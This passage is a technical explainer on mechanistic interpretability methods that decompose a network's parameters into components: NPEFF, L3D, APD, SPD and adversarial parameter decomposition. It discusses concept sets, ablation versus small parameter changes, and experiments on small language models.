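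NPEFF also has trouble with inputs that combine components. On the input (2, 2), the scaled Fisher matrix of the two-neuron network has ½ in all four entries. The two separate output weights can rebuild the diagonal entries but not the other two, which account for half of the matrix's squared size. NPEFF must either leave this error in place or use a third component for the combination. In a task with two classes, every Fisher matrix is one gradient multiplied by itself, so two different components can never rebuild it exactly. This may partly explain why 512 components left a reconstruction loss of about 0.4 on a two-class sentiment task, where reconstructing nothing would give a loss of 1.

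### Testing NPEFF on a language model

Matena and Raffel applied the method to the 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, an open language model. The tasks were judging sentiment, sorting questions by topic, identifying what a user wants, and answering trivia questions. One component's highest-ranked inputs were all questions about losing weight quickly, and another's were all questions about the year a famous person died.

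To check whether such themes were common, they showed annotators groups of top-ranked inputs, with random groups as controls. The annotators saw a definite or possible theme in 78% of the components for the topic task and 90% for trivia, compared with 3% and 1% of the random groups. This is decent evidence that the top-ranked groups are not arbitrary, but it does not show that the network relies on the themes people see.

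Changing the parameters gives more direct evidence. Matena and Raffel first recovered each direction from its compressed form, which is possible if most of the direction's entries are close to zero. They removed its overlap with the other components and moved the network's parameters along what remained. They then divided the average KL divergence on the component's 16 top-ranked inputs by the average on random inputs.

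| Task | Classes | Components found | Ratio for NPEFF | Ratio for gradient clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 512 | 16.5 | 3.8 |
| Topic | 10 | 2,048 | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| User's intent | 151 | 512 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Trivia | Open-ended | 2,048 | 45.1 | 33.0 |

The top-ranked inputs had slightly smaller Fisher matrices than the random inputs, so they were not unusually sensitive to parameter changes in general, and the ratios reflect the choice of direction. Reporting only the more selective sign of each change raises all the figures slightly. Matena and Raffel moved the parameters a distance of 20, compared with 0.1 in the 2023 experiments, so this tests selectivity under a fairly large change, whereas the definition of a concept set uses a small one.

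G-NPEFF, a variant that needs less computation, replaces the Fisher matrix with the gradient for the predicted class. Its ratios were slightly higher on all four tasks, ranging from 15.5 to 51.1. But selectivity isn't all we want from a decomposition, because a method can score well by finding only the parts that dominate each prediction.

Matena and Raffel therefore looked for components whose 16 top-ranked inputs share a correct label but not a predicted label. Such a component apparently tracks the right answer even when other parts of the network outweigh it. On the task with 151 intents, 20.5% of NPEFF's components met this criterion, compared with 1.8% of G-NPEFF's and none of the gradient clusters. The figure was 6.3% for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions.

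These outvoted components were useful. SmolLM2 got 63.8% of the sentiment examples right without worked examples in its prompt, and 91.6% with six well-chosen ones. Matena and Raffel built a simple classifier using only the decomposition of the model without worked examples. It adds up NPEFF coefficients according to the correct label each component tracks. The classifier reached 88.7% and agreed with the model given six examples on 89% of inputs. They conclude that the worked examples mostly help the model apply abilities it already has. The classifier did need correct labels to decide which components to count, so the model could not have reached 88.7% unaided. Still, the same method reached only 84.8% with gradient clusters and 65.3% with a standard matrix decomposition of the gradients.

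The researcher chooses the number of components. As that number grows, components tend to split into more specific ones, so no single level of detail is right. Runs that started from different random numbers gave substantially similar decompositions, though these varied more when there were many components.

### Local loss landscape decomposition

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), a 2025 method from Chrisman and colleagues, uses gradients instead of Fisher matrices. It takes the gradient of the divergence between the changed output and a reference output, which is different from the original output. If L3D measured divergence from the original output, the gradient would always be zero at the original parameters, because the divergence has its minimum there. NPEFF avoids this problem by measuring how sharply the divergence from the original output curves upwards.

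Chrisman and colleagues considered three references: equal values for all classes, the average output over the data, and the output for another randomly chosen input. They chose the last. Equal values ignore the data, and an average may not resemble any output that the network really gives. All three seemed to work in early prototypes, though they did not compare them rigorously. For an input $x_i$ and a reference $y_r$, the method computes the gradient

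$$g = \nabla_W D\big(f(x_i, W),\, y_r\big)$$

where $W$ stands for the parameters and $D$ for the divergence.

In the two-neuron network, with squared error as $D$ and only the output weights allowed to vary, this gradient is twice the difference between the two scores, multiplied by $(h_1, h_2)$. For input A with E as the reference, the scores are 1 and −1, so the gradient is (8, 0). With B as the reference, the two scores are equal and the gradient is zero, even though A's score depends on $h_1$, so one reference is not enough to tell whether an input's score depends on a component.

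L3D then tries to rebuild every gradient from a few directions. It learns two matrices, $V^{\text{in}}$ and $V^{\text{out}}$. The first turns a gradient into one number per direction. The method keeps the largest of these numbers, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. The second matrix, whose columns are the directions themselves, turns the remaining numbers back into a gradient. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the relative error:

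$$L = \frac{\lVert g - V^{\text{out}} \Lambda V^{\text{in}} g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here $\Lambda$ selects which numbers to keep. Chrisman and colleagues keep the top 10% across a whole batch, so with 32 inputs and five directions, they keep 16 of the 160 numbers. They may keep several directions for one input and none for another.

Limiting how many numbers are kept favours components that affect few inputs. If only one direction can be used to rebuild each gradient in the two-neuron network, the separate output weights rebuild A's gradient of (8, 0) exactly. With (1, 1) and (1, −1) scaled to length 1, using either direction gives (4, 4) or (4, −4), an error of 71%. Training would therefore move the directions towards the separate weights.

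Each direction contains one number for every parameter, so learning many directions in full would take a lot of memory. Chrisman and colleagues therefore learn only low-rank directions. A matrix of rank one is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so for a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix it takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. They also restrict the rank because they expect a part of the network that handles few features to have a lower rank than the whole.

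After training, L3D ranks the inputs for direction $k$ by the size of the $k$-th entry of $V^{\text{in}} g$, averaged over many references. This doesn't require running any modified networks, but the ranking can disagree with the concept set when directions overlap. Suppose the two directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and an input's gradient is $(1, 1)$. The second direction alone can reconstruct the gradient, so an exact reconstruction gives the first direction a value of zero and ranks the input last for it. But moving the parameters along $(1, 0)$ still changes the divergence at a rate of 1. The ranking can therefore suggest candidates for the concept set but can't replace it.

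### Networks with known parts

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks. They trained each one on data in which few features are active at a time, so they had a good idea of what the components should be.

| What the network computes | Expected components | What L3D found | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of 5 features, through 2 hidden dimensions | One per feature | 5, one per feature | 19% |
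| 10 weighted sums of 10 features, through 5 hidden dimensions | One per input feature | 10, one per input feature | 6.4% |
| Weighted sums of 30 features that are active in groups of 5 | One per group | 6, one per group, and 2 unused | — |
| Squares of 5 features, through 4 hidden layers | One per feature | 5, one per feature | 32% |

In the first network, the directions for encoding the features were almost exactly parallel to the network's own. The errors are harder to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference between features that are active together, and much of the 32% error to keeping too few directions. With five directions and a 10% limit, each input keeps half a direction on average. The first network had the same settings, so keeping too few directions may have added to its error too.

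The second network is a harder test because its components share parameters. The weights leading to one output contain information about all ten input features, so no weight belongs to a single component. For each direction L3D found, Chrisman and colleagues multiplied the weights along the main path to estimate the coefficients of the weighted sums. The estimates had a squared correlation of 0.92 with the true coefficients, apart from overall scale. This is the most convincing of the four results because it compares estimated coefficients with true ones, while the others mostly depend on whether plots of the directions look as expected.

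For the third network, they supplied eight directions although they expected only six components, because training often got stuck at a poor solution without the extra two. Each group has five features, which should require directions of rank 5, but rank 1 worked almost as well. We therefore cannot infer the rank of the mechanism from a good reconstruction.

The network that squares its inputs was meant to be a hard test for L3D, because its output does not change linearly with its parameters. Chrisman and colleagues varied the number of directions, and L3D still found directions for single features. With three directions, it covered three of the five features. With 10 or 15, the error fell, but more directions went unused.

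Moving the squaring network along one direction mainly affected the relevant inputs. When Chrisman and colleagues moved it along two directions at once, the two matching outputs changed mostly independently. In the first network, they could completely stop a feature from being copied by moving far enough along its direction. So in these small networks, slopes at the original parameters predict the effects of fairly large changes. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that slopes also work well in large networks because those have more parameters than they need, but warn that a different way of training networks could remove this advantage.

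### A story-writing model and an image classifier

The first real network that Chrisman and colleagues decomposed was a language model with about 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They used 10,000 short texts and looked for 100 directions in one attention block, a part of the model that moves information between words. (It is block 7 in the main text but block 4 in the appendix.) The reconstruction error was 40%.

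Many of the directions have an obvious theme. The top-ranked texts for one end in "Thank", where the next word is "you". For another, they end in "Once upon". For a third, they end in a character's name followed by "and", where the model has to supply a second name. Chrisman and colleagues judge most of the directions interpretable, including ones that detect phrases, points of grammar or the subject of an earlier clause. But unlike Matena and Raffel, they did not use random groups as controls, and they describe the ten directions they discuss as "cherry-picked".

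The top-ranked texts can also be unrepresentative of the rest of the set. For one of the ten directions, nearly all the listed texts are about playing with toys or friends. But the method used that direction for 41% of inputs, and it is unlikely that so many of the texts are about playing. The interpretation of the "Thank" direction is more believable, since the method used that direction for only 2.3% of inputs.

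Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one convolutional block of the second network, a compact image classifier called MobileNetV3-Small, using 10,000 small photographs. The error was lower, at 23%, but many directions were harder to interpret, so a lower error apparently doesn't guarantee clearer components. Some directions responded to animal faces, colours, backgrounds or particular objects, and 40% were never used. Chrisman and colleagues suggest that marking the relevant pixels would help, because a direction may depend on a shape that is hard to notice in a whole picture.

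The L3D paper reports no tests on either real network in which a component was changed and the effect on other inputs measured. Its rankings for those networks are based entirely on slopes. L3D therefore has better evidence than NPEFF on networks with known parts, but much weaker evidence on real ones.

### Grouping training examples by gradient

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) uses a similar decomposition to find what a language model learned from additional training. It computes gradients from the error on each training example, so it needs no reference output. Rosser trained Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, on 5,000 instructions with answers, adjusting 2.2 million added parameters. Rosser then rescaled the gradients with an approximate Fisher matrix, so that steps of the same length would have similar effects in every direction. Finally, the method searched for a set of 500 directions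 from which each gradient could be rebuilt using only a few.

The clearest directions grouped examples by type of task, such as short factual questions, grammar corrections and simple arithmetic, rather than by subject. Rosser scored each of the 500 directions by how similar the gradients of its top 20 examples were, with 1 meaning they all point the same way. Only 43 scored above 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the directions as noise or overly broad mixtures.

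Moving the model's parameters along five selected directions changed the matching behaviour. The share of answers with bulleted lists rose from 33% to 94% when the parameters moved one way and fell to zero when they moved the other way. For another component, requests for missing information fell from 50% to zero. The component for bulleted lists had a similarity score of 0.103, so a direction with a low score can still change behaviour.

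However, about 40 of the 100 test questions for each behaviour were neutral and did not invite it. If 94 answers contained bulleted lists, at least about 34 of those must have been answers to neutral questions. The direction controls bulleted lists, but at that strength it also affects many inputs that don't call for one. *Gradient Atoms* is good evidence that gradients can reveal ways to steer a model, but weaker evidence that the resulting components have narrow concept sets.

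*ELROND* (2026) decomposes gradients from image-generating diffusion models. It compares principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most, with a sparse autoencoder limited to a fixed number of directions per gradient. It favors the autoencoder for finding directions that people can interpret.

### Cost and limits

Both main methods need a lot of compute or memory. NPEFF needs several gradients per input, so Matena and Raffel recommend G-NPEFF when there are few classes or the model is nearly always confident. L3D needs only one gradient per input and reference, but storing its directions can take a lot of memory. Without the low-rank restriction, a matrix of 100 directions for the story-writing model would contain 800 million numbers, and L3D learns two such matrices. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed only one block of each real network to save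 memory and time, so they did not test whether L3D can find components that span a large network.

Preferring components that affect few inputs can also hide parts of a network that affect every input. In the two-neuron network, the score includes a constant of −1. Changing that constant by 0.2 shifts the score on all six inputs, so its concept set contains all six. Chrisman and colleagues ask whether a decomposition should include this kind of "scaffolding", and leave the question open. It seems reasonable to include it, since an explanation of the network would be incomplete without the constant, but then the number of affected inputs cannot be the only criterion.

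L3D's components do not have to add up to the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that L3D rebuilds gradients, whereas related methods rebuild the weights themselves. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues is one of these related methods, and it tests components by removing them instead of changing them slightly. A direction that training left unused has no effect on any gradient, so L3D can rebuild the gradients without finding it.

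*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) raises the more general doubt that a learned decomposition may reflect the goal of the decomposition method rather than the network's own computation. It avoids the problem by studying networks trained to have few non-zero weights, where each weight can serve as a component without any decomposition. This doesn't help with networks already trained in the usual way. For those, the best available answer is to alter the components and see which outputs change. NPEFF's components passed that test on four language tasks, which would be hard to explain if they were only a product of the method.

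## What changes when components are removed instead of slightly changed?

NPEFF and L3D find components through the effects of small changes, or through slopes that predict those effects. Other methods use ablation, which means removing all or part of a component. If the output for an input stays the same no matter how much of the component we remove, the network did not need the component for that input.

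Removing a component can change the output even when a slight change to the component does not. Suppose a component supplies an amount $a$ and the output is $y = \min(1, a)$. At $a = 2$, a 10% change moves $a$ to 1.8 or 2.2, and $y$ stays at 1. Removing the component sets $a$ to 0, so $y$ drops to 0.

| $a$ | $y$ | $y$ after a 10% cut | $y$ after removal | Share of the component needed to keep $y$ |
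|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.05 | 1 | 0.945 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5% |

With a threshold of 0.02, the concept set for a 10% change contains only the inputs with $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1.05$. Removing the component also affects the inputs with $a = 2$ and $a = 20$, where the output depends on the component being there but not on its exact strength.

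Removing a component is an extreme case of the changes used to define a concept set. If $v$ is the component at its full size, then $\varepsilon = -1$ removes it, and values between −1 and 0 weaken it. Removal never strengthens a component, so it can miss inputs that a small increase would affect. In the two-neuron network, removing the output weight of $h_1$ changes the scores of A, C and F to −1. The labels of A and C become negative, but F was already negative, so the label-change set is {A, C}. For 20% changes, it was {C, F}.

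Complete removal can also miss a dependence that partial ablation would reveal. Suppose a component has value $a = 2$ and the output is $|a - 1|$. The output is 1 with or without the component, but halving the component's value changes the output to 0. The later methods in this family detect such cases because they also use partial ablations.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method in this family, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Its example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but the paper contends that a single direction in parameter space implements it. Changing the parameters along that direction changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while removing the direction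 should make no difference on any other input.

APD starts with a set of components, each as long as the network's whole parameter vector. Training pushes their sum towards the original parameters and penalizes components that span many layers or have high rank. It also trains the network to work with few components at a time. To do this, APD runs the original network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network using the sum of the $k$ components with the highest estimates as its parameters, and adjusts the components so that the new output matches the original one. In practice, $k$ is an average over a batch of inputs.

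APD removes components but uses slopes to choose which ones. This can go wrong when $y = \min(1, a)$ and $a = 2$. The slope there is zero, so APD may leave the component out of the top $k$, even though removing it drops the output to 0. Training on that input then adjusts only the components APD kept, which makes the mistake hard to correct.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists this reliance on gradients as one of three problems with APD. Another is memory, since 100 components take as much space as 100 copies of the network. The third is choosing $k$, since APD recovered the known parts of toy networks only for a narrow range of settings, and nobody knows the right $k$ for a real network in advance.

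### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so SPD can still separate features in superposition.

SPD replaces both $k$ and the gradient estimates with causal importance, a number $g$ from 0 to 1 for each subcomponent and input. It is the fraction of the subcomponent that must be kept for the output to stay the same. A value of 0.95 means that up to 5% of the subcomponent can be removed. For $y = \min(1, a)$, the last column of the table gives the causal importance, which is 0.5 at $a = 2$.

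Measuring causal importance directly would require trying every combination of ablations. SPD instead trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict it, and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

where $r$ is a random number. If $g = 1$, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If $g = 0$, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. Training makes the output of the masked network match the original output and at the same time penalizes high values of $g$. Without the penalty, predicting 1 everywhere would be a perfect solution, because SPD would then never ablate anything.

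Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on networks with known parts. In one that compresses five features into two dimensions, SPD's subcomponents pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the network's weights and matched their lengths to within about 1%. APD's components had been around 10% too short. When the team added a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes the two numbers on unchanged, to the middle of the network, SPD still found the expected parts, but APD did not.

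A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. SPD split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the weights leading out of them into 50 subcomponents that mostly matter together, whereas APD had found 100 separate ones. The SPD paper attributes APD's result to a badly chosen $k$. That is plausible, but the researchers had not been sure beforehand what the right answer for the outgoing weights was, so this part of the test is weaker evidence than the rest. SPD also succeeded on a version with the neurons spread over three layers, where APD had failed, although the results for networks with several layers varied with the random starting point.

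### Adversarial parameter decomposition

SPD's random masks are too weak a test for language models, because a network has a huge number of possible ablations and random ones seldom include the most damaging. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on random masks could perform well on average, but a deliberate search found masks that gave outputs worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds such a search to training.

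The damaging combinations matter because they can expose a decomposition that reproduces the network's outputs without explaining them. Suppose we invent one component for each training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example and has causal importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component, with causal importance 0 on every input, makes up the difference from the original parameters. If we ran only the components marked as important, every output would be correct, but we would have learned nothing about the network because the decomposition is just a lookup table. It fails when we can keep or remove the unimportant components in any combination, because the components invented for other examples then disturb the output.

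Under the same requirement, VPD should also treat components that cancel each other out as important. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5.

Each training step of VPD goes as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a remainder, so that the parts always add up exactly to the original weights. The remainder always has causal importance 0, and a penalty keeps it small.
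2. Run the original network on a batch of texts and pass its activations to the causal importance function. This function is a separate network that predicts $g$ for every subcomponent at every position in every text.
3. Compute one group of masks with random values of $r$, and another with values that an optimizer has adjusted to push the output as far as possible from the original.
4. Run the network with each group of masks and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
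5. Adjust the subcomponents and the causal importance function to reduce both divergences and the penalties for using many or complicated subcomponents.

The causal importance function can use activations from the whole network, whereas each of SPD's small predictors received only one number, the strength of its own subcomponent's response. This matters because later layers can determine whether an early subcomponent has any effect, as the second neuron did in the porch lamp example.

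The penalty for using many subcomponents is the sum of $|g|^p$ over all subcomponents. During training, $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance $g$.

Having rank one already limits how complicated a subcomponent can be, but the researchers noticed that some subcomponents still did two unrelated jobs. The first penalty gives no reason to split them. If a subcomponent matters at eight positions, and splitting it would give two that matter at four positions each, the count is eight either way. VPD therefore adds a second penalty:

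$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \log_2(1+n_c)$$

where $N$ is the number of positions in the batch and $n_c$ is the sum of $|g|^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over those positions. Leaving out the factor $1/N$, the unsplit subcomponent costs $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$, and the two halves together cost $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$. The penalty thus favours subcomponents that matter on few inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and chose it largely because it worked.

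VPD also restricts the adversary. Subcomponents that the network isn't using on an input still contribute small random errors, which normally cancel out. An unrestricted adversary could remove all the subcomponents that push the output in one direction, leaving the errors in the other direction uncancelled. To prevent this, VPD keeps the values of $r$ from one training batch to the next and improves them slightly each time, so they cannot be fitted to particular texts. For evaluation, the adversary must use one value per subcomponent for a whole batch.

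### Sets of inputs from causal importance

Causal importance gives each subcomponent a graded concept, and a threshold turns it into a set:

$$\{\,x : g_c(x) > \tau\,\}$$

For a language model, an input $x$ is one position in a text, together with the words around it.

Depending on the threshold, one list of causal importances can in principle provide the concept set for either small changes or removal. Suppose that $g$ is exact and that we ablate only one component. If an input has $g$ above 0.9, then some cut of less than 10% changes the output. With $y = \min(1, a)$, a threshold of 0.9 gives the inputs with $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1.05$, which is the concept set we found with a 10% change. A threshold of 0 adds $a = 2$ and $a = 20$, the other inputs where removal changes the output. Neither threshold finds inputs where the output changes only when the component gets stronger.

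An intermediate threshold is harder to interpret. At $a = 20$ the causal importance is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 excludes this input even though removing the component would change the output from 1 to 0. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues describe VPD's predictions as largely binary, and raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 barely affected how well the remaining subcomponents reproduced the language model.

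Raising the threshold to 0.1 made the sets much more coherent. The team showed a language model several inputs from a subcomponent's set and one from outside it, and asked it to pick the outsider, which a random guess would do 20% of the time. The model did much better with the higher threshold. This may mean that low causal importances are mostly noise, though the weaker members of a set may just be harder to describe.

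The inputs on which a subcomponent is causally important can differ greatly from its activating set, as one subcomponent in an attention layer shows. The layer computes a "query" for each position in the text and "keys" for that position and the earlier ones, and moves information from positions whose keys match the query. The subcomponent is part of the query weights and responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is", "seemed" and "remain", so its activating set alone would suggest the label "linking verb". But it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem", and usually not after "she" or "they".

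This happens because a query has no effect without a matching key. Two key subcomponents match this query subcomponent. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The detector they form is crude, since it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Still, the query subcomponent works like the porch lamp's movement detector, which responded just as strongly by day but affected the lamp only at night.

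### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of texts. They decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices, but not the matrices that convert words to and from activations. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 had an average causal importance above one millionth. At a typical position in a text, 205 of these (about 2%) had any causal importance.

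The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text when it keeps different subcomponents. Small differences in prediction error are hard to judge, so the last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same error.

| What the model keeps | Prediction error | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
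| Important subcomponents, and random parts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with $g > 0$ | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with $g > 0.1$ | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only subcomponents with $g > 0.5$ | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A model that has had 12% of its training has learned a lot, but the 205 subcomponents clearly leave something out. The 16-million-direction dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 10% by the same measure, and it replaced only one layer of that model, while VPD replaced nearly everything. The models are so different that the comparison is only rough.

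Resistance to the adversary is poor. After 20 steps of searching for bad masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. By comparison, giving all 50,277 words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary the same probability would keep the divergence below 11. So ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents wrecks the model, though these combinations take some effort to find.

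The team also compared VPD with transcoders, an activation-based method. A transcoder imitates a block of neurons with a much larger number of simple units, only a few of which are active at a time. When each method used its standard training, VPD gave better predictions for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce the model's internal activations. With matched training goals, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though the transcoders overfit to the goal they were trained on and VPD did not. On the test with outsiders, VPD's sets (at a threshold of 0.1) scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

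The researchers repeated the decomposition with room for half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million words or word fragments. With transcoders, the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available, because broad units split into ever narrower ones. The stable count suggests that VPD's results reflect the model and not just the method's settings. The exact number means less because it depends on what counts as active. A criterion based on average causal importance gave almost 10,000.

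### Tracing single predictions

Causal importances can also show which parts of the network contribute to a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues recomputed the causal importances for this word alone, again with an adversary, and 150 subcomponents remained. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each subcomponent influences the others.

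Two routes stand out. The first starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first layer respond to women and female names, among other things. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to "lost". Removing the last subcomponent on this route from the original model changed its top prediction to "his". The second route detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. For "The prince lost his crown", the same procedure kept 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the previous 150 but not the ones that carry the female information.

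Without the adversary, six subcomponents were enough to predict "her". They gave it a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's, and also worked for "The lady lost her crown". But when an adversary ablated the others, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150 subcomponents. The six are therefore not the full mechanism, because they cannot keep other parts of the model from producing a different word.

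In the second example, the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing two subcomponents in the later layers reduced this to 0.046, and the model switched to other closing symbols such as ")". It apparently still had information that something was open, but not which kind of bracket. Removing the subcomponents that write the output of the second attention layer at that position reduced the probability of ">" even further, to 0.015. In a reduced model that kept only the important subcomponents, the same removal had almost no effect, and the probability of ">" stayed near 1. From the reduced model alone, the researchers would have concluded that this attention layer was irrelevant.

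If components are real parts of a model, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and rewrote it to produce the letter "o", which turns every emoticon into a surprised face. *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, calls the change precise and predictable and says its side effects are about as low as those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges a performance gap. In the detailed results, however, small trained add-ons to the same weight matrix did better than the manual edit on every measure when trained on 947 examples. With ten examples, they disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did, but the rest of the data more. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, so the edit shows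 what is possible in a favourable case.

### Grouping parts by the inputs on which they matter

So far, we have started with a component and collected its inputs. We can also do the reverse and combine parts that matter on the same inputs into a single component. SPD and VPD need a step like this because each of their subcomponents lies in one weight matrix, while a mechanism may span several.

In the toy networks for SPD, the groups were obvious. For example, the 50 subcomponents in the outgoing weights mattered together, so Bushnaq and colleagues treated them as one component of rank 50. For VPD, the researchers wrote an algorithm that merges subcomponents step by step, as long as this shortens the description of which parts matter where. If two subcomponents both matter at positions 3, 8 and 15, one list of positions covers both. If the second also matters at 40 other positions, merging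 them would mark the first as needed in 40 places where it isn't.

One of the resulting components, which appeared in the bracket example, has one subcomponent in the second attention layer and two in the third. All three matter mainly on opening angle brackets. The algorithm grouped them because their sets of inputs matched, and the researchers had not picked them out as a group themselves.

The algorithm compares causal importances only at the same position in a text. Some mechanisms, such as induction heads, work across positions. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. Its query and key parts might never matter at the same position, so the algorithm would put them in separate groups. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping carefully, and seldom used it because they could understand most subcomponents individually.

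Grouping parts by their inputs also has a weakness shared by all concepts defined as sets. It cannot distinguish parts whose inputs happen to coincide in the data, so two parts with the same set of inputs may still do different jobs.

### Objections and replies

The poor result against a determined adversary is the most serious problem for VPD, because the case for the method depends on unimportant subcomponents being removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the decomposition isn't as robust as they would like, and expect a better adversary during training to help. They also argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because it would rule out good decompositions over tiny errors that add up only under very unusual ablations. In their view, the decomposition should withstand the ablations that people actually want to make. This standard is sensible for editing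 a model but less satisfying for explaining what the model has learned, because the explanation would depend on which ablations we want to make. They also admit that they don't know how much robustness is enough.

Redundancy is another difficulty. Suppose two components each supply 1 and the output is $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. For every permitted ablation to leave the output at 1, the components' causal importances must add up to at least 1. With $p = 0.4$, the penalty is 1 for values of 1 and 0, but about 1.5 for two values of 0.5, so it pushes VPD to treat one component as fully important and the other as fully unimportant. Nothing in the network determines which one gets the 1. The SPD paper mentions a related case, in which the network compensates for an ablation, and concludes that a component can be causally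 important even though the output doesn't depend on it. A component's set from causal importance should therefore be read together with the sets of other components. Removing each component separately would be just as misleading here, because both sets would be empty.

The causal importances are also only predictions made by a large network. Going by its published dimensions, the eight layers of VPD's causal importance function contain about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the whole language model. One could worry that the function performs the computation that the components are supposed to explain. The ablations partly guard against this, because removing a component wrongly predicted to be unimportant changes the output. But the function does not explain why a component matters on one input and not on another. Somebody has to work that out by tracing the interactions by hand,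 as with the linking verbs.

The worked examples also don't fully explain the model's computation. The connection strengths between subcomponents are slopes, so they have the same limitation as APD's estimates, and nobody could calculate the model's output from them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the connections as a basic picture of how information flows.

Removal also has advantages over small changes. It measures large effects directly, while L3D relies on slopes, which can miss these effects where an output has levelled off. It doesn't require choosing the size of the change, and removing part of the parameters avoids having to choose whether to replace ablated activations with zero, an average or some other value. However, training with removal requires running the altered network repeatedly. Once a component has been found, a researcher can do both tests. If removal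 changes the output and a small change does not, as with $\min(1, a)$ at $a = 2$, the component is necessary on that input but stronger than it has to be.

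## Why do some components have an empty concept?

A component can be essential and still have an empty concept set. In the example with $y = \min(1, a)$, if $a$ were 2 on every input, no small change to the component would alter any output, but removing it would. Concept sets can also be empty for other reasons, some of which suggest that the component is useless. Finding out which reason applies usually takes another calculation or experiment.

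### Components that do nothing on the data

Suppose we add a third neuron to the two-neuron network, with an output weight of 1:

$$h_3 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 10)$$

Among the six inputs, A and B have the largest sum, which is 3. The total inside $h_3$ therefore never rises above −7, and the neuron outputs zero on all six. Changing its output weight by 20%, or even multiplying it by 1,000, would not change any score, so the concept set is empty for every size of change and every threshold.

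We can recognise this case by recording the neuron's output on the data and then trying other inputs. On the input (6, 6), $h_3$ outputs 2, and changing its output weight by 20% moves the score by 0.4. Adding that one input to the data would give the component a concept. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were ratings out of five, no input could activate $h_3$, so adding more data would not help.

A component can also have no effect even if it isn't part of a silent neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues mention parameters that read a direction at right angles to the activations. For example, a component that reads $x_1 - x_2$ gets zero whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. In other cases, the component is active but a later part of the network blocks its effect. For example, if we had tested the porch lamp only in daylight, its movement detector would have responded strongly to people, but its concept set would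 still have been empty.

Researchers call a neuron dead if it never activates on a large collection of data. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead neurons in several language models. In models with ReLU neurons, they counted a neuron as dead if its output was exactly zero on every input. Other models use smoother activation functions that rarely give exact zeros, so for those they counted a neuron as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

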